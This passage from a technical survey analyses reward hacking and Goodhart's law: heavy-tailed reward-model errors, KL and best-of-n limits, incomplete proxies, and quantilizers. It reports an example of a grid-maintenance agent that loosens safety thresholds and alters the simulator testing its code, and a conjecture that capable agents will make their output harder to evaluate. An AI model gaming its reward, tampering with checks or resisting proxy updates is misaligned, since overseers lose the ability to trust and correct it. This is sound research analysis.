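| Threshold | Keep the top 0.27% | 4.36 | 2.18 |
| Best-of-n | n = 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| KL penalty | β = 0.41 | 4.86 | 2.43 |

The KL penalty does better because its policy has the highest average proxy reward possible at a given divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses a standard inequality to bound the gain in reward in terms of the divergence and the tails of the reward under the reference policy. For a normal proxy reward, the gain is at most √(2 · KL) standard deviations, and the last row reaches this bound.

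### Light and heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if P(Z > x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that e^(tx) · P(Z > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0. The Pareto distribution, a power law with P(Z > x) = 1/xᵃ for x above 1, is heavy-tailed, and so are the log-normal and Student's t distributions. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

When two independent variables have a very large sum, both are usually large if they are normal, but if they are heavy-tailed, one is usually extreme and the other ordinary. If a proxy score is the sum of true quality and error, a very high score may therefore be evidence of a good output or only of a huge error, depending on their distributions.

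Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are correct, with a true reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a true reward of 0. For three kinds of independent error, the table shows what share of the answers with a given proxy score are correct.

| Error | Score 3 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 92% | 99.99% | Almost 100% |
| Laplace (two-sided exponential), scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
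| Pareto, exponent 2 | 77% | 58% | 51% |

A wrong answer needs an error one unit larger than a correct answer does to get the same score. For a normal error, the larger error is less likely by a factor that grows as the score rises. For a Laplace error, the factor is always e. For the Pareto error, the factor is (s/(s − 1))³ at score s, which approaches 1 as s grows, so an extreme score provides almost no evidence about whether the answer is correct.

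Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version for best-of-n sampling with bounded true rewards and independent errors. As n grows, the average true reward approaches its maximum under normal errors, levels off below it under Laplace errors, and returns to the reference policy's average under heavy-tailed errors. In the Pareto example, the share of correct answers rises from 50% to a peak of about 73% at n = 4, then falls to 57% at n = 100 and 52% at n = 1,000.

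The true reward may start to fall only when n is too large to matter in practice. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with n up to 512, the true reward fell in every setting where the error had a Student's t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, where the tail is much thinner but still heavy, the true reward rose over the whole range of n. A higher correlation between proxy and true reward delayed and weakened the fall but did not prevent it.

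### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, distinguishes useless from harmful optimization by the correlation between proxy and true reward among the outputs with the highest proxy rewards. They call Goodhart's law weak when this correlation is near zero, so that selecting harder is useless, and strong when it is negative, so that selecting harder does harm.

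The weak form of Goodhart's law occurs when the error is exponentially distributed and the true reward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Once the proxy exceeds a certain threshold, its correlation with the true reward is exactly zero and the average true reward stays constant. If the error follows a power law instead, the average true reward rises as the proxy increases, then falls sharply and ends at its original value.

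The correlation turns negative because extreme power-law errors tend to overshoot a threshold in proportion to its height. With the Pareto error from the example above and a threshold of 100, a correct answer passes only if its error is at least 99. Such errors average 198, so the correct answers that pass have an average score of 199. A wrong answer passes only if its error is at least 100, and the wrong answers that pass have a higher average score of 200.

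For small power-law errors and a bounded true reward, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting a share of outputs no smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. A correlation of 0.99 would then justify selecting the top 14% but no smaller share, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This guide is rough, and normal errors need no such limit. If the true reward also follows a power law, the result depends on whether the reward or the error has the heavier tail. When the true reward has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top outputs approaches 1.

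El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system whose designer underestimates how quickly users become hooked on what they have already seen. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the proxy and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score among all the settings was 56,539. The errors looked heavy-tailed, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat such a simple model as compelling evidence.

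*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the true reward. It also adds a benign form of Goodhart's law and redefines the strong and weak forms by where the true reward ends up.

| Form | 2024 definition | 2025 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Not used | The correlation fades to zero, but the true reward approaches its maximum |
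| Weak | The correlation is near zero | The true reward stays below its maximum |
| Strong | The correlation is negative | The true reward falls to its minimum |

A bounded true reward with an independent power-law error is therefore strong Goodhart by the 2024 definition, because selection eventually does harm, but weak Goodhart by the 2025 definition, because the true reward falls back only to its average.

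The benign case arises when R and Z are jointly normal, even if they are correlated. If the proxy reward exceeds a high threshold m, the average true reward is approximately

m · (Var(R) + Cov(R, Z)) / (Var(R) + Var(Z) + 2 Cov(R, Z))

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that R has a larger variance than Z, which guarantees that the numerator is positive. The numerator is also the covariance between the true reward and the proxy. So for jointly normal variables, if the proxy is positively correlated with the true reward before selection, stronger selection on the proxy always raises the true reward.

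Their second example has a true reward that is never negative and an error that tends to be largest when the true reward is close to zero. The error on its own follows a power law. Selecting for the proxy then drives the true reward to zero, its minimum. They find that the true reward falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. They measure the strength of selection by the threshold, and fewer outputs pass the same threshold when the tail is lighter, which explains the apparent conflict with the earlier results. Among the top share α of outputs, the average true reward is about α whatever the tail's exponent.

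Dependence can do even more damage if the true reward has no lower limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has a heavier tail when the true reward is lower, and selection drives the average true reward to minus infinity. The error has the same mean and variance at every level of true reward, so a designer who checked only those would not detect the problem.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

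Developers add a KL penalty partly to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a small KL divergence gives no such protection when the error is heavy-tailed. In what the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference policy, but no more true reward than the reference policy.

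Take the Pareto error with exponent 2. Errors above one million have a probability of 10⁻¹² and an average of two million. Suppose a new policy produces outputs with such errors with probability 0.00001 and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average proxy reward rises by 0.00001 × 2,000,000 = 20. The KL divergence is about

0.00001 · (ln(10⁻⁵ / 10⁻¹²) − 1) ≈ 0.00015 nats

With a sufficiently heavy-tailed error, moving probability 10⁻⁸ onto errors above one billion can raise the average proxy reward by 20 with a KL divergence of only about 0.0000002 nats. If the error is independent of the true reward, the average true reward doesn't change. With a standard normal error, even 0.00015 nats could raise the average error by at most 0.017, and raising it by 20 would take 200 nats.

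The results of Kwa and colleagues cover different models of optimization and don't all need the same assumptions.

| Optimization | Tails | Independence needed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies with a small KL divergence | Heavy-tailed proxy reward | No | Some of these policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward |
| Policies with a small KL divergence | Light-tailed reward | No | The gain in that reward is limited and vanishes as the divergence goes to zero |
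| KL penalty, with β going to zero | Light-tailed error and true reward | Yes | True reward grows without limit |
| Threshold going to infinity | Error heavy-tailed and sufficiently heavier than the true reward | Yes | True reward returns to its original average |
| Threshold going to infinity | Error lighter than any exponential | Yes | True reward grows without limit |

The first two rows together give catastrophic Goodhart. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence can't change it much, even when the heavy-tailed proxy reward becomes very large. The first result also applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. The two results in which the true reward grows without limit also require it to have no upper bound.

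Kwa and colleagues' third result requires the true reward R and the error Z to be independent, a condition they leave out of the statement but acknowledge later. The factor exp(R̃/β) is the product of exp(R/β) and exp(Z/β), so under independence training changes the distribution of true reward exactly as it would if R were the reward. If the error is heavy-tailed, exp(Z/β) has an infinite mean and no optimal policy exists.

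These theorems show that bad policies exist, not that training will find them. With a fixed penalty, many policies have a very high penalized reward, and some may also have a high true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the danger is greater when developers adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a target. The policy could then trade the quality of its ordinary answers for more extreme errors on rare ones, because those errors dominate the average and quality adds little to it. They support this with a toy model, not a proof.

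Best-of-n sampling avoids the extreme version of the problem because it makes no output more than n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the tail of the proxy reward falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), best-of-n raises the average proxy reward by at most the order of (log n)^(1/θ). The average proxy reward can therefore grow only slowly with n, but the true reward can still return to its original average.

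They also prove that limiting Rényi divergence bounds the proxy gain under such tails. Like chi-squared divergence, Rényi divergence of order above 1 penalizes large probability ratios more heavily than KL does. The theorem doesn't cover Pareto errors, because power laws fall more slowly than exp(−x^θ) for any θ.

### Light tails are not always enough

Errors without heavy tails can also cause a decline if their spread depends on the true reward. Gui and colleagues prove that when the error is normal but its variance differs between levels of true reward, best-of-n eventually selects outputs from the level with the largest variance. If that level is below average, the result is worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulations, this happened even though the proxy ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

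*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when the turn comes if the scores of correct and wrong answers are both normal. Let μ be the mean and σ the standard deviation of the scores, with subscript c for correct answers and w for wrong ones. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

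n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If the means are one point apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, the safe number of samples, n*, is about 7. If the second standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. A small mistake in estimating a standard deviation can therefore change n* by a factor of several hundred.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true reward, yet the average true reward stays bounded as the selection threshold rises. The true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. At high thresholds, nearly all surviving outputs come from that middle range. The paper gives the limit of the average true reward as 0. The correct limit is 1, which is still finite, because selection within that range favors outputs with higher true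 reward.

### Measurements on reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant scores and the Starling scores on chatbot text looked approximately normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

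Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the experiments also included a search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best sequence scored only about 2 points above the chatbot's average, and the chatbot was almost certain never to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chatbot. Nothing in these two models therefore resembles the Pareto case, in which a policy can reach extreme errors with little KL divergence.

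This evidence is limited because they measured the proxy reward, not its error, and searched only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The first gap may matter less, since two heavy-tailed parts would not usually have a light-tailed sum. But a sample can also miss a heavy tail altogether. If one output in a million had a Pareto error and the rest had normal errors, about 97% of samples of 30,000 would contain no Pareto error. Gui and colleagues prove a corresponding limit for best-of-n, where no finite pool of outputs can show that the true reward will keep rising once n exceeds the size of the pool.

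Tails can also change with the outputs being scored. Zhang and colleagues note that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a policy to attack a reward model with token sequences that could be meaningless as text, the scores developed a heavier upper tail under a KL penalty. A second reward model's scores rose and then fell under the KL penalty, but rose and leveled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4. All the penalties used the same coefficient, and Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases, so some of the stability may reflect a stricter penalty.

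Light-tailed errors alone don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall as they optimized learned rewards. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true reward, because outputs that exploit a reward model's mistakes may also be worse. They don't rule out that the reward models in those experiments had heavier tails.

Direct tests of best-of-n suggest that declines occur but are uncommon. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of tasks and reward models, with 32 answers per prompt. The few failures at the top of the score range were all in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers per math problem, one reward model performed well when it was given the question. When it was given only the answers, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was six percentage points lower at n = 256.

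*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that strong Goodhart is the plausible default for general-purpose AI and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems give some support to the second claim, since rare errors can go unseen until selection is strong enough to expose them. They don't establish the first, because the outcome depends on tails and dependence that nobody has measured for such systems.

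### Bounded rewards

Strictly speaking, no reward model that reads texts of limited length can have a heavy tail, because there are finitely many such texts and one of them has the highest score. Capping the reward also rules out the infinite limit in catastrophic Goodhart. If the reward always lies between 0 and 1, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats can raise its average reward by at most about 0.009.

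Capping the error at a high value changes little in practice. If the designer caps the Pareto error at one million, the policy described above still gains 10 points of proxy reward with a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well up to sufficiently large values.

A low cap helps only if the divergence is also small. At a divergence of 5.9 nats, a policy can confine itself to outputs that make up 0.27% of what the reference policy produces. If that share of outputs is wrong but receives the maximum score, the policy can produce only those. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) also warns that rare, extreme scores can dominate selection when the proxy reward lies between 0 and 1.

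If squeezing the scores into a fixed range preserves their order, it does not change which answer best-of-n selects, because best-of-n depends only on ranks. In the Pareto example, replacing each score s with s/(1 + s) keeps every score below 1, but the share of correct answers still peaks at 73% and falls to 52% at n = 1,000.

Bounding can also introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent trained on bounded profits would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

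## Proxies that leave something out, under unlimited optimization

A proxy can perfectly measure everything it includes and still leave out something that matters. For example, a video site can measure clicks more easily than its users' well-being. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an agent optimizes such a proxy without limit.

### Attributes that compete for resources

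In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, each with a minimum value. True utility U, which represents the true reward, rises with every attribute. A state s is possible if it satisfies the constraint C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so the attributes compete for shared resources. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them. The agent moves through possible states and eventually brings the proxy arbitrarily close to its highest possible value, or raises it without limit if it has no upper bound.

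Their first theorem states that if the agent settles in a state, every unnamed attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the agent could lower an unnamed attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a named one, and so increase the proxy further.

Suppose there are two goods, whose amounts can't total more than 100, and the agent starts with 20 of each. The proxy counts only the first good. The table gives true utility when it is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, and when it is the sum of their natural logarithms.

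| First good | Second good | Utility with square roots | Utility with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 8.9 | 6.0 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 | 7.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | Minus infinity |

The agent first uses up the spare resources, which raises utility in both cases. After that, it can get more of the first good only by taking from the second. With square-root utility, the total then falls from 13.4 to 10, still above its starting value but below the 14.1 from an even split. With logarithmic utility, the total drops below its starting value once less than 4.2 of the second good remains, and then falls without limit.

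### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the exact condition for unbounded loss, which is that the set of possible states with true utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded) for every u. If this condition holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually lowers true utility to any given level, provided that some attribute the proxy omits has a low enough minimum. If the set is not compact for some u, the result does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

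The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among the possible states with utility of at least u, which exists by compactness. From that state, the agent can still raise the proxy by taking more from an attribute the proxy omits. Any state with a higher proxy value must have utility below u.

The logarithmic example meets the condition if the attributes are the logarithms of the amounts. Neither logarithm can exceed ln 100, so if they add up to at least u, neither can be lower than u − ln 100. The final loss depends on the minimum amount of the second good. If that minimum is 0.01, utility ends at about 0, and if it is 0.00000001, utility ends at about −13.8. With square roots instead of logarithms, losing the last of the second good lowers utility only slightly, so the loss stays bounded.

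Compactness fails when one good can fully replace the other. Suppose utility is the sum of the two amounts and the second amount can become negative, like a debt. The agent can then move resources to the first good forever while utility stays at 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the utility gained per unit of resources an attribute's sensitivity. They show that, under some further conditions on U and C, loss can become unbounded when an attribute's sensitivity falls toward zero as the attribute grows.

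They illustrate the model with a recommender system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Whichever two attributes the proxy includes, utility eventually falls below its starting value. This example doesn't quite fit the theorem, because pushing an attribute below zero increases its square and so frees no resources. If the proxy is the sum of two attributes, utility ends at 14.1 out of a possible 20.

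The theorem establishes that full optimization does harm, which is a stronger result than showing that the proxy and true utility are a hackable pair. But it relies heavily on the assumption that all attributes compete. An omitted attribute is safer if the named ones depend on it. If producing the first good in the two-good example requires a tenth as much of the second, the agent stops at about 90.9 of the first and 9.1 of the second, where logarithmic utility is 6.7, higher than at the start.

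### Restricting the agent or updating the proxy

One remedy is to forbid the agent from changing attributes the proxy leaves out. If the proxy equals true utility with those attributes held at their starting values, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. In the two-good example, the agent stops at 80 and 20. This remedy is difficult to apply because the agent has to leave many attributes unchanged that nobody has listed.

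Another remedy is to let a person replace the proxy or switch the agent off at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the agent can be wasteful, because before the person can react, the agent might destroy a large amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. In the worst case, the best response is to switch the agent off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which takes from unnamed attributes only to benefit named ones. With such an agent, any small improvement in the proxy also improves true utility if the proxy names the attributes with the highest sensitivities. The person can repeat this step, updating the proxy as sensitivities change.

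When there are 80 units of the first good and 20 of the second, square-root utility is twice as sensitive to the second good as to the first. If the person now names the second good as the proxy instead of the first, the agent moves resources back, and utility rises from 13.4 to 14.1 at an even split. The person must then stop the agent, or it will continue to 0 and 100, where utility is again 10. The agent must therefore change the world slowly enough for the person to react, and it must not interfere with updates to the proxy.

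Updating the proxy guarantees improvement but not the best possible state. With more attributes, the guarantee ends when the most sensitive attribute left out of the proxy matters as much as the least sensitive one in it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies reaches the best state if utility is concave and the constraint is convex. At each step, the proxy includes the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent leaves all others unchanged. The person still has to know how sensitive every attribute is, including those that were too hard to put in the proxy.

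### How many bits a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure what a proxy leaves out in bits of information. In their model, the designer chooses a fixed proxy that scores outcomes, not the actions leading to them. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and maximizes the proxy.

They define performance as catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a threshold v, which lies between the results of two agents that don't know the true reward. The first agent also knows nothing about the environment. It is useless but mostly harmless, like a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and stays down. The second understands the environment perfectly but maximizes an arbitrary reward, and may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants.

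The main theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed. It also assumes that they are independent of what the agent can bring about. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must then carry at least this much information about the true reward:

(1/p) · [ v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b)) ] bits

Here b is the average true reward from maximizing the best uninformed reward function, plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could produce it if it tried. The attainability p is the highest of these chances.

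The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to produce. The proxy must identify enough good outcomes that at least one is likely to be attainable. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, this takes about a million outcomes. Under the independence assumption, the designer can't infer anything about one outcome from the others.

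Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. They suggest that describing one outcome, meaning a complete record of future events, might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative and not part of the theorem. With v = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p = 0.000001, the formula requires only 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. Even with b = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, it requires about 21 megabytes. For the bracket alone to reach a terabyte, b would have to be about 2 to the power of −16 trillion. Whether a safe proxy needs an impractical amount of information therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

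Independent rewards for different outcomes are also unrealistic, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. A second theorem groups outcomes into cells. Rewards are equal within a cell and independent between cells, and p becomes the chance that the agent can reach a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this doesn't necessarily help, because p stays the same if the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable.

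That is an extreme case. If a cell contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a million, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, so the factor 1/p falls from a million to 1.6. A broad category such as "the power stays on" might be attainable in nearly every environment, even if no particular sequence of events is.

The assumption that true reward is independent of attainability is questionable too, because people form many of their preferences around what is possible in their world. The theorem also doesn't cover proxies that the designer updates while the agent acts, a remedy that Marklund and colleagues propose. In their example, the grid agent loosens safety thresholds to reduce protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator that tests its code. A designer who noticed this could change the proxy, but other failures might remain.

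They also prove that limited optimization can make a poor proxy useful. For any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy with at most that much information that, when optimized to some level, makes the agent do better than the harmless uninformed baseline. This requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true return. The proof constructs such a proxy by adding a tiny multiple of the true reward to independent random noise, so that slight optimization favors better policies on average.

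This is an existence result, so it doesn't guarantee a large improvement or specify how far a designer should optimize. The noise in a real proxy may also depend on the true reward. Marklund and colleagues claim that their results apply to any objective that modern development methods produce. But they acknowledge that developers often stop training early and deploy a fixed model, which doesn't explicitly maximize its reward while in use. Whether such a model would behave as if it did is a separate question.

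### The finite-evaluation model

Economists studied incomplete proxies long before AI developers did. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled workers with several tasks and showed that rewarding the measurable ones can draw effort away from the rest. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt this model to AI using five axioms:

- The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
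- The evaluation reduces these N dimensions to a smaller number K.
- The agent's behavior responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited amount of effort.
- When an agent has several tools, each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does a fixed fraction of the pairs of tools.

Each dimension has a true weight w, and each evaluated dimension has a reward weight r. The main result also assumes that the agent behaves as if it were maximizing an objective in which an evaluated dimension has weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unevaluated one has weight (1 − λ)w. Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the evaluation drives the agent's behavior. Effort on each dimension has diminishing returns.

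Wang and Huang prove from these assumptions that the agent puts too little effort into unevaluated dimensions and therefore achieves less true value than it could. For example, suppose the agent divides 100 units of effort between two dimensions, each with a true weight of 1, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation covers only the first dimension, also with weight 1. If λ is 0.5, the agent spends 80 units on the first dimension and 20 on the second, for a true value of 13.4, while an even split would give 14.1. As λ approaches 1, the split approaches 100 and 0 and the true value approaches 10, as in the two-good example.

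The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends mostly on the added assumption, which gives unevaluated dimensions a lower weight from the start. The axiom of finite evaluation doesn't imply this. True value in the model is a single number, a weighted sum of all the dimensions. An evaluator that reported that number would reduce N dimensions to one and still reward the best allocation of effort. As Wang and Huang say in reply to a similar objection, a single score discards most of the information about quality, but this harms the agent's choice of effort only if the score weights the dimensions incorrectly. A real evaluator probably would weight them incorrectly, and the size of those errors matters more than how many numbers it reports.

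Wang and Huang also propose a distortion index, the ratio of the agent's weight on a dimension to the true weight, which a designer could estimate before deployment. In their model, whether the agent overinvests in a dimension depends on how its index compares with the others, not on whether it is above 1. This contradicts their statement that the agent overinvests in an evaluated dimension exactly when its reward weight exceeds its true weight. If the reward weight in the example above is 0.8 instead of 1, the index is 0.9, but the agent still puts 76 units of effort into the first dimension when the best amount is 50.

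*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, adapts the index to measure how well a set of tests covers each dimension. If no test covers honesty, for instance, honesty gets the maximum distortion score of 1. The best-covered dimension always scores 0, however few tests cover it. The library also multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the number of tools, a heuristic that does not come from the theory.

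Wang and Huang use the fifth axiom to prove that, if every pair of an agent's tools interacts, evaluation coverage approaches zero whenever evaluation effort grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. An agent with 100 tools would have 5,050 dimensions, and an evaluation that covers ten dimensions per tool would cover about 20% of them. With 1,000 tools there would be 500,500 dimensions, and covering ten per tool would reach only about 2%. If each tool interacted with at most ten others, the number of dimensions would grow only linearly, and evaluation effort that also grew linearly could keep up.

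The paper's main result doesn't show that lower coverage always causes more distortion, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that reward hacking becomes more severe without bound as coverage falls. With square-root production, λ = 0.5 and all true and reward weights equal to 1, the loss of true value is about 5% at 20% coverage but only 0.9% at 2% coverage. At very low coverage, the evaluation diverts little effort, and the agent allocates the rest according to its own concern for true value. The loss can grow if the reward on each evaluated dimension increases as coverage shrinks, but the axioms don't require that increase.

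Wang and Huang also conjecture that beyond some level of capability, an agent will spend part of its effort making its output harder to evaluate, and that the designer may then be worse off with a more capable agent. In partial support, they argue that as an agent's resources grow, additional honest work gains it less, while manipulating the evaluation may gain it more. They haven't proved that a single threshold exists in general, and they leave experimental tests of the whole model to future work.

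### Quantilizers

If no available proxy is safe to maximize, a designer can limit how strongly the agent optimizes the proxy it is given. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one way to do this, quantilization, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction of a reference distribution. This distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them.

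A quantilizer that uses the top 1% makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. For any harm that is never negative,

expected harm ≤ 100 × expected harm under the reference policy

The bound holds even if the proxy leaves out the harm entirely or has heavy-tailed errors. If the reference policy causes an accident once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee. Best-of-100 sampling satisfies the same bound for the same reason.

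In the two-good example, suppose the reference policy uses all 100 units and chooses every split with equal probability. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of splits under the proxy leaves between 0 and 1 unit of the second good. Its average logarithmic utility is 3.6, whereas full optimization would drive utility to minus infinity. But the reference policy averages 7.2, so the quantilizer does worse than not optimizing. Its guarantee limits harm but does not ensure any improvement in true utility.

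Quantilization also addresses an objection to agents that aim only for a good enough result. Such an agent might build another agent that maximizes without restraint, since that would be an effective way to reach its target. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the reference policy almost never does.

The guarantee depends on how safe the reference policy is. If that policy causes a serious accident in 1% of decisions, the bound allows a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of actions to cause one every time. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent chooses each of ten actions separately from the top 1%, a particular sequence can become up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as under the reference policy. Quantilizing over complete ten-step plans would limit the increase to a factor of 100, but the designer would need a reference distribution that is safe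 over whole plans.

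## Why an accurate reward model can still yield a bad policy

A quantilizer limits harm by putting a fixed cap on the ratio of each action's probability to its probability under the reference policy. The same ratio determines how much errors in a learned reward can worsen the policy. Developers usually test a reward model on outputs similar to its training data. A low average error on those outputs doesn't guarantee a good policy, because optimization changes which outputs the policy produces.

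### From average error to regret

Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward model's average absolute error on the reference policy's outputs is 0.01. If that policy produces one output with probability 0.001, the model can overrate it by 10 and score everything else perfectly, since 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. A policy that maximizes the model's score then produces this output every time, even if it is the worst one available.

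A reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, can be high even if the model scores a bad output above all others. If only about 0.2% of random pairs include that output and the model ranks the rest correctly, its accuracy is at least 99.8%. The harm grows with optimization strength. Best-of-10 sampling returns the bad output about 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time.

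Average error does limit regret if the policies stay close enough to the data. Let μ₀ be the distribution of the data, ε the average absolute error under it, π* the best policy and π̂ the policy that maximizes the proxy. Regret splits into three parts:

J(π*, R) − J(π̂, R) = [J(π*, R) − J(π*, R̃)] + [J(π*, R̃) − J(π̂, R̃)] + [J(π̂, R̃) − J(π̂, R)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest proxy return. The other two are at most the average error under π* and under π̂. If neither policy makes any output more than C times as likely as in the data, each of these averages is at most Cε, so

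regret ≤ 2Cε

With C = 5 and ε = 0.01, regret is at most 0.1. A policy that always produces the rare output has C = 1,000, which raises the bound to 20 and makes it useless. A slightly more careful argument removes the factor of 2, because the two policies' probabilities for any output differ by at most C times its probability in the data.

The largest ratio C can be huge because of a single output. Squared error allows an average ratio instead. If ε₂ is the root-mean-square error under μ₀, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

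average error under π ≤ ε₂ · √(1 + χ²(μ ‖ μ₀))

Regret is at most the sum of this quantity for π* and π̂. The term 1 + χ², called a coverage coefficient, is the policy's average probability ratio to the data. A policy that raises one output's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 and otherwise follows the data has a largest ratio of 100 but a coverage coefficient of only about 2. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same inequality to derive their correlation bound.

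### Why trusting the fitted reward fails

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example in which more data doesn't help. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the two relevant features have true weights of −1 and 0.1.

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1, 1 | −0.9 |
| a₂ | 1, 0 | −1 |
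| a₃ | 0, 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0, 1 | 0.1 |

A person makes n comparisons, all between a₁ and a₂ except the last, which is between a₂ and a₃. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person prefers one action to another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in reward. The person therefore prefers a₂ to the better a₃ about 27% of the time.

When that happens, the reward that best fits the data has a positive first weight, and maximizing it selects a₁ or a₂ instead of a₄. As n grows, the expected regret approaches about 0.27, while the average squared error over the compared pairs shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Zhu and colleagues state that the expected regret is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, but their proof assumes n above 500.

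Zhu and colleagues propose pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest return consistent with the data. Only one comparison provides evidence about the first weight, so a₁ and a₂ keep a large penalty. The other n − 1 comparisons measure the second feature, which is the only feature that differs between a₃ and a₄. The penalty for a₄ relative to a₃ therefore shrinks like 1/√n, even if the person never sees a₄. They prove that regret under pessimism also shrinks like 1/√n, and that in general no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

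The guarantee assumes known features and a linear reward. For nonlinear rewards, the paper's bound on the estimation error contains a term that doesn't vanish with more data. The paper suggests that penalties for leaving the original policy could approximate pessimism in neural networks. Whether such a penalty works depends on its form.

### Chi-squared penalties as pessimism

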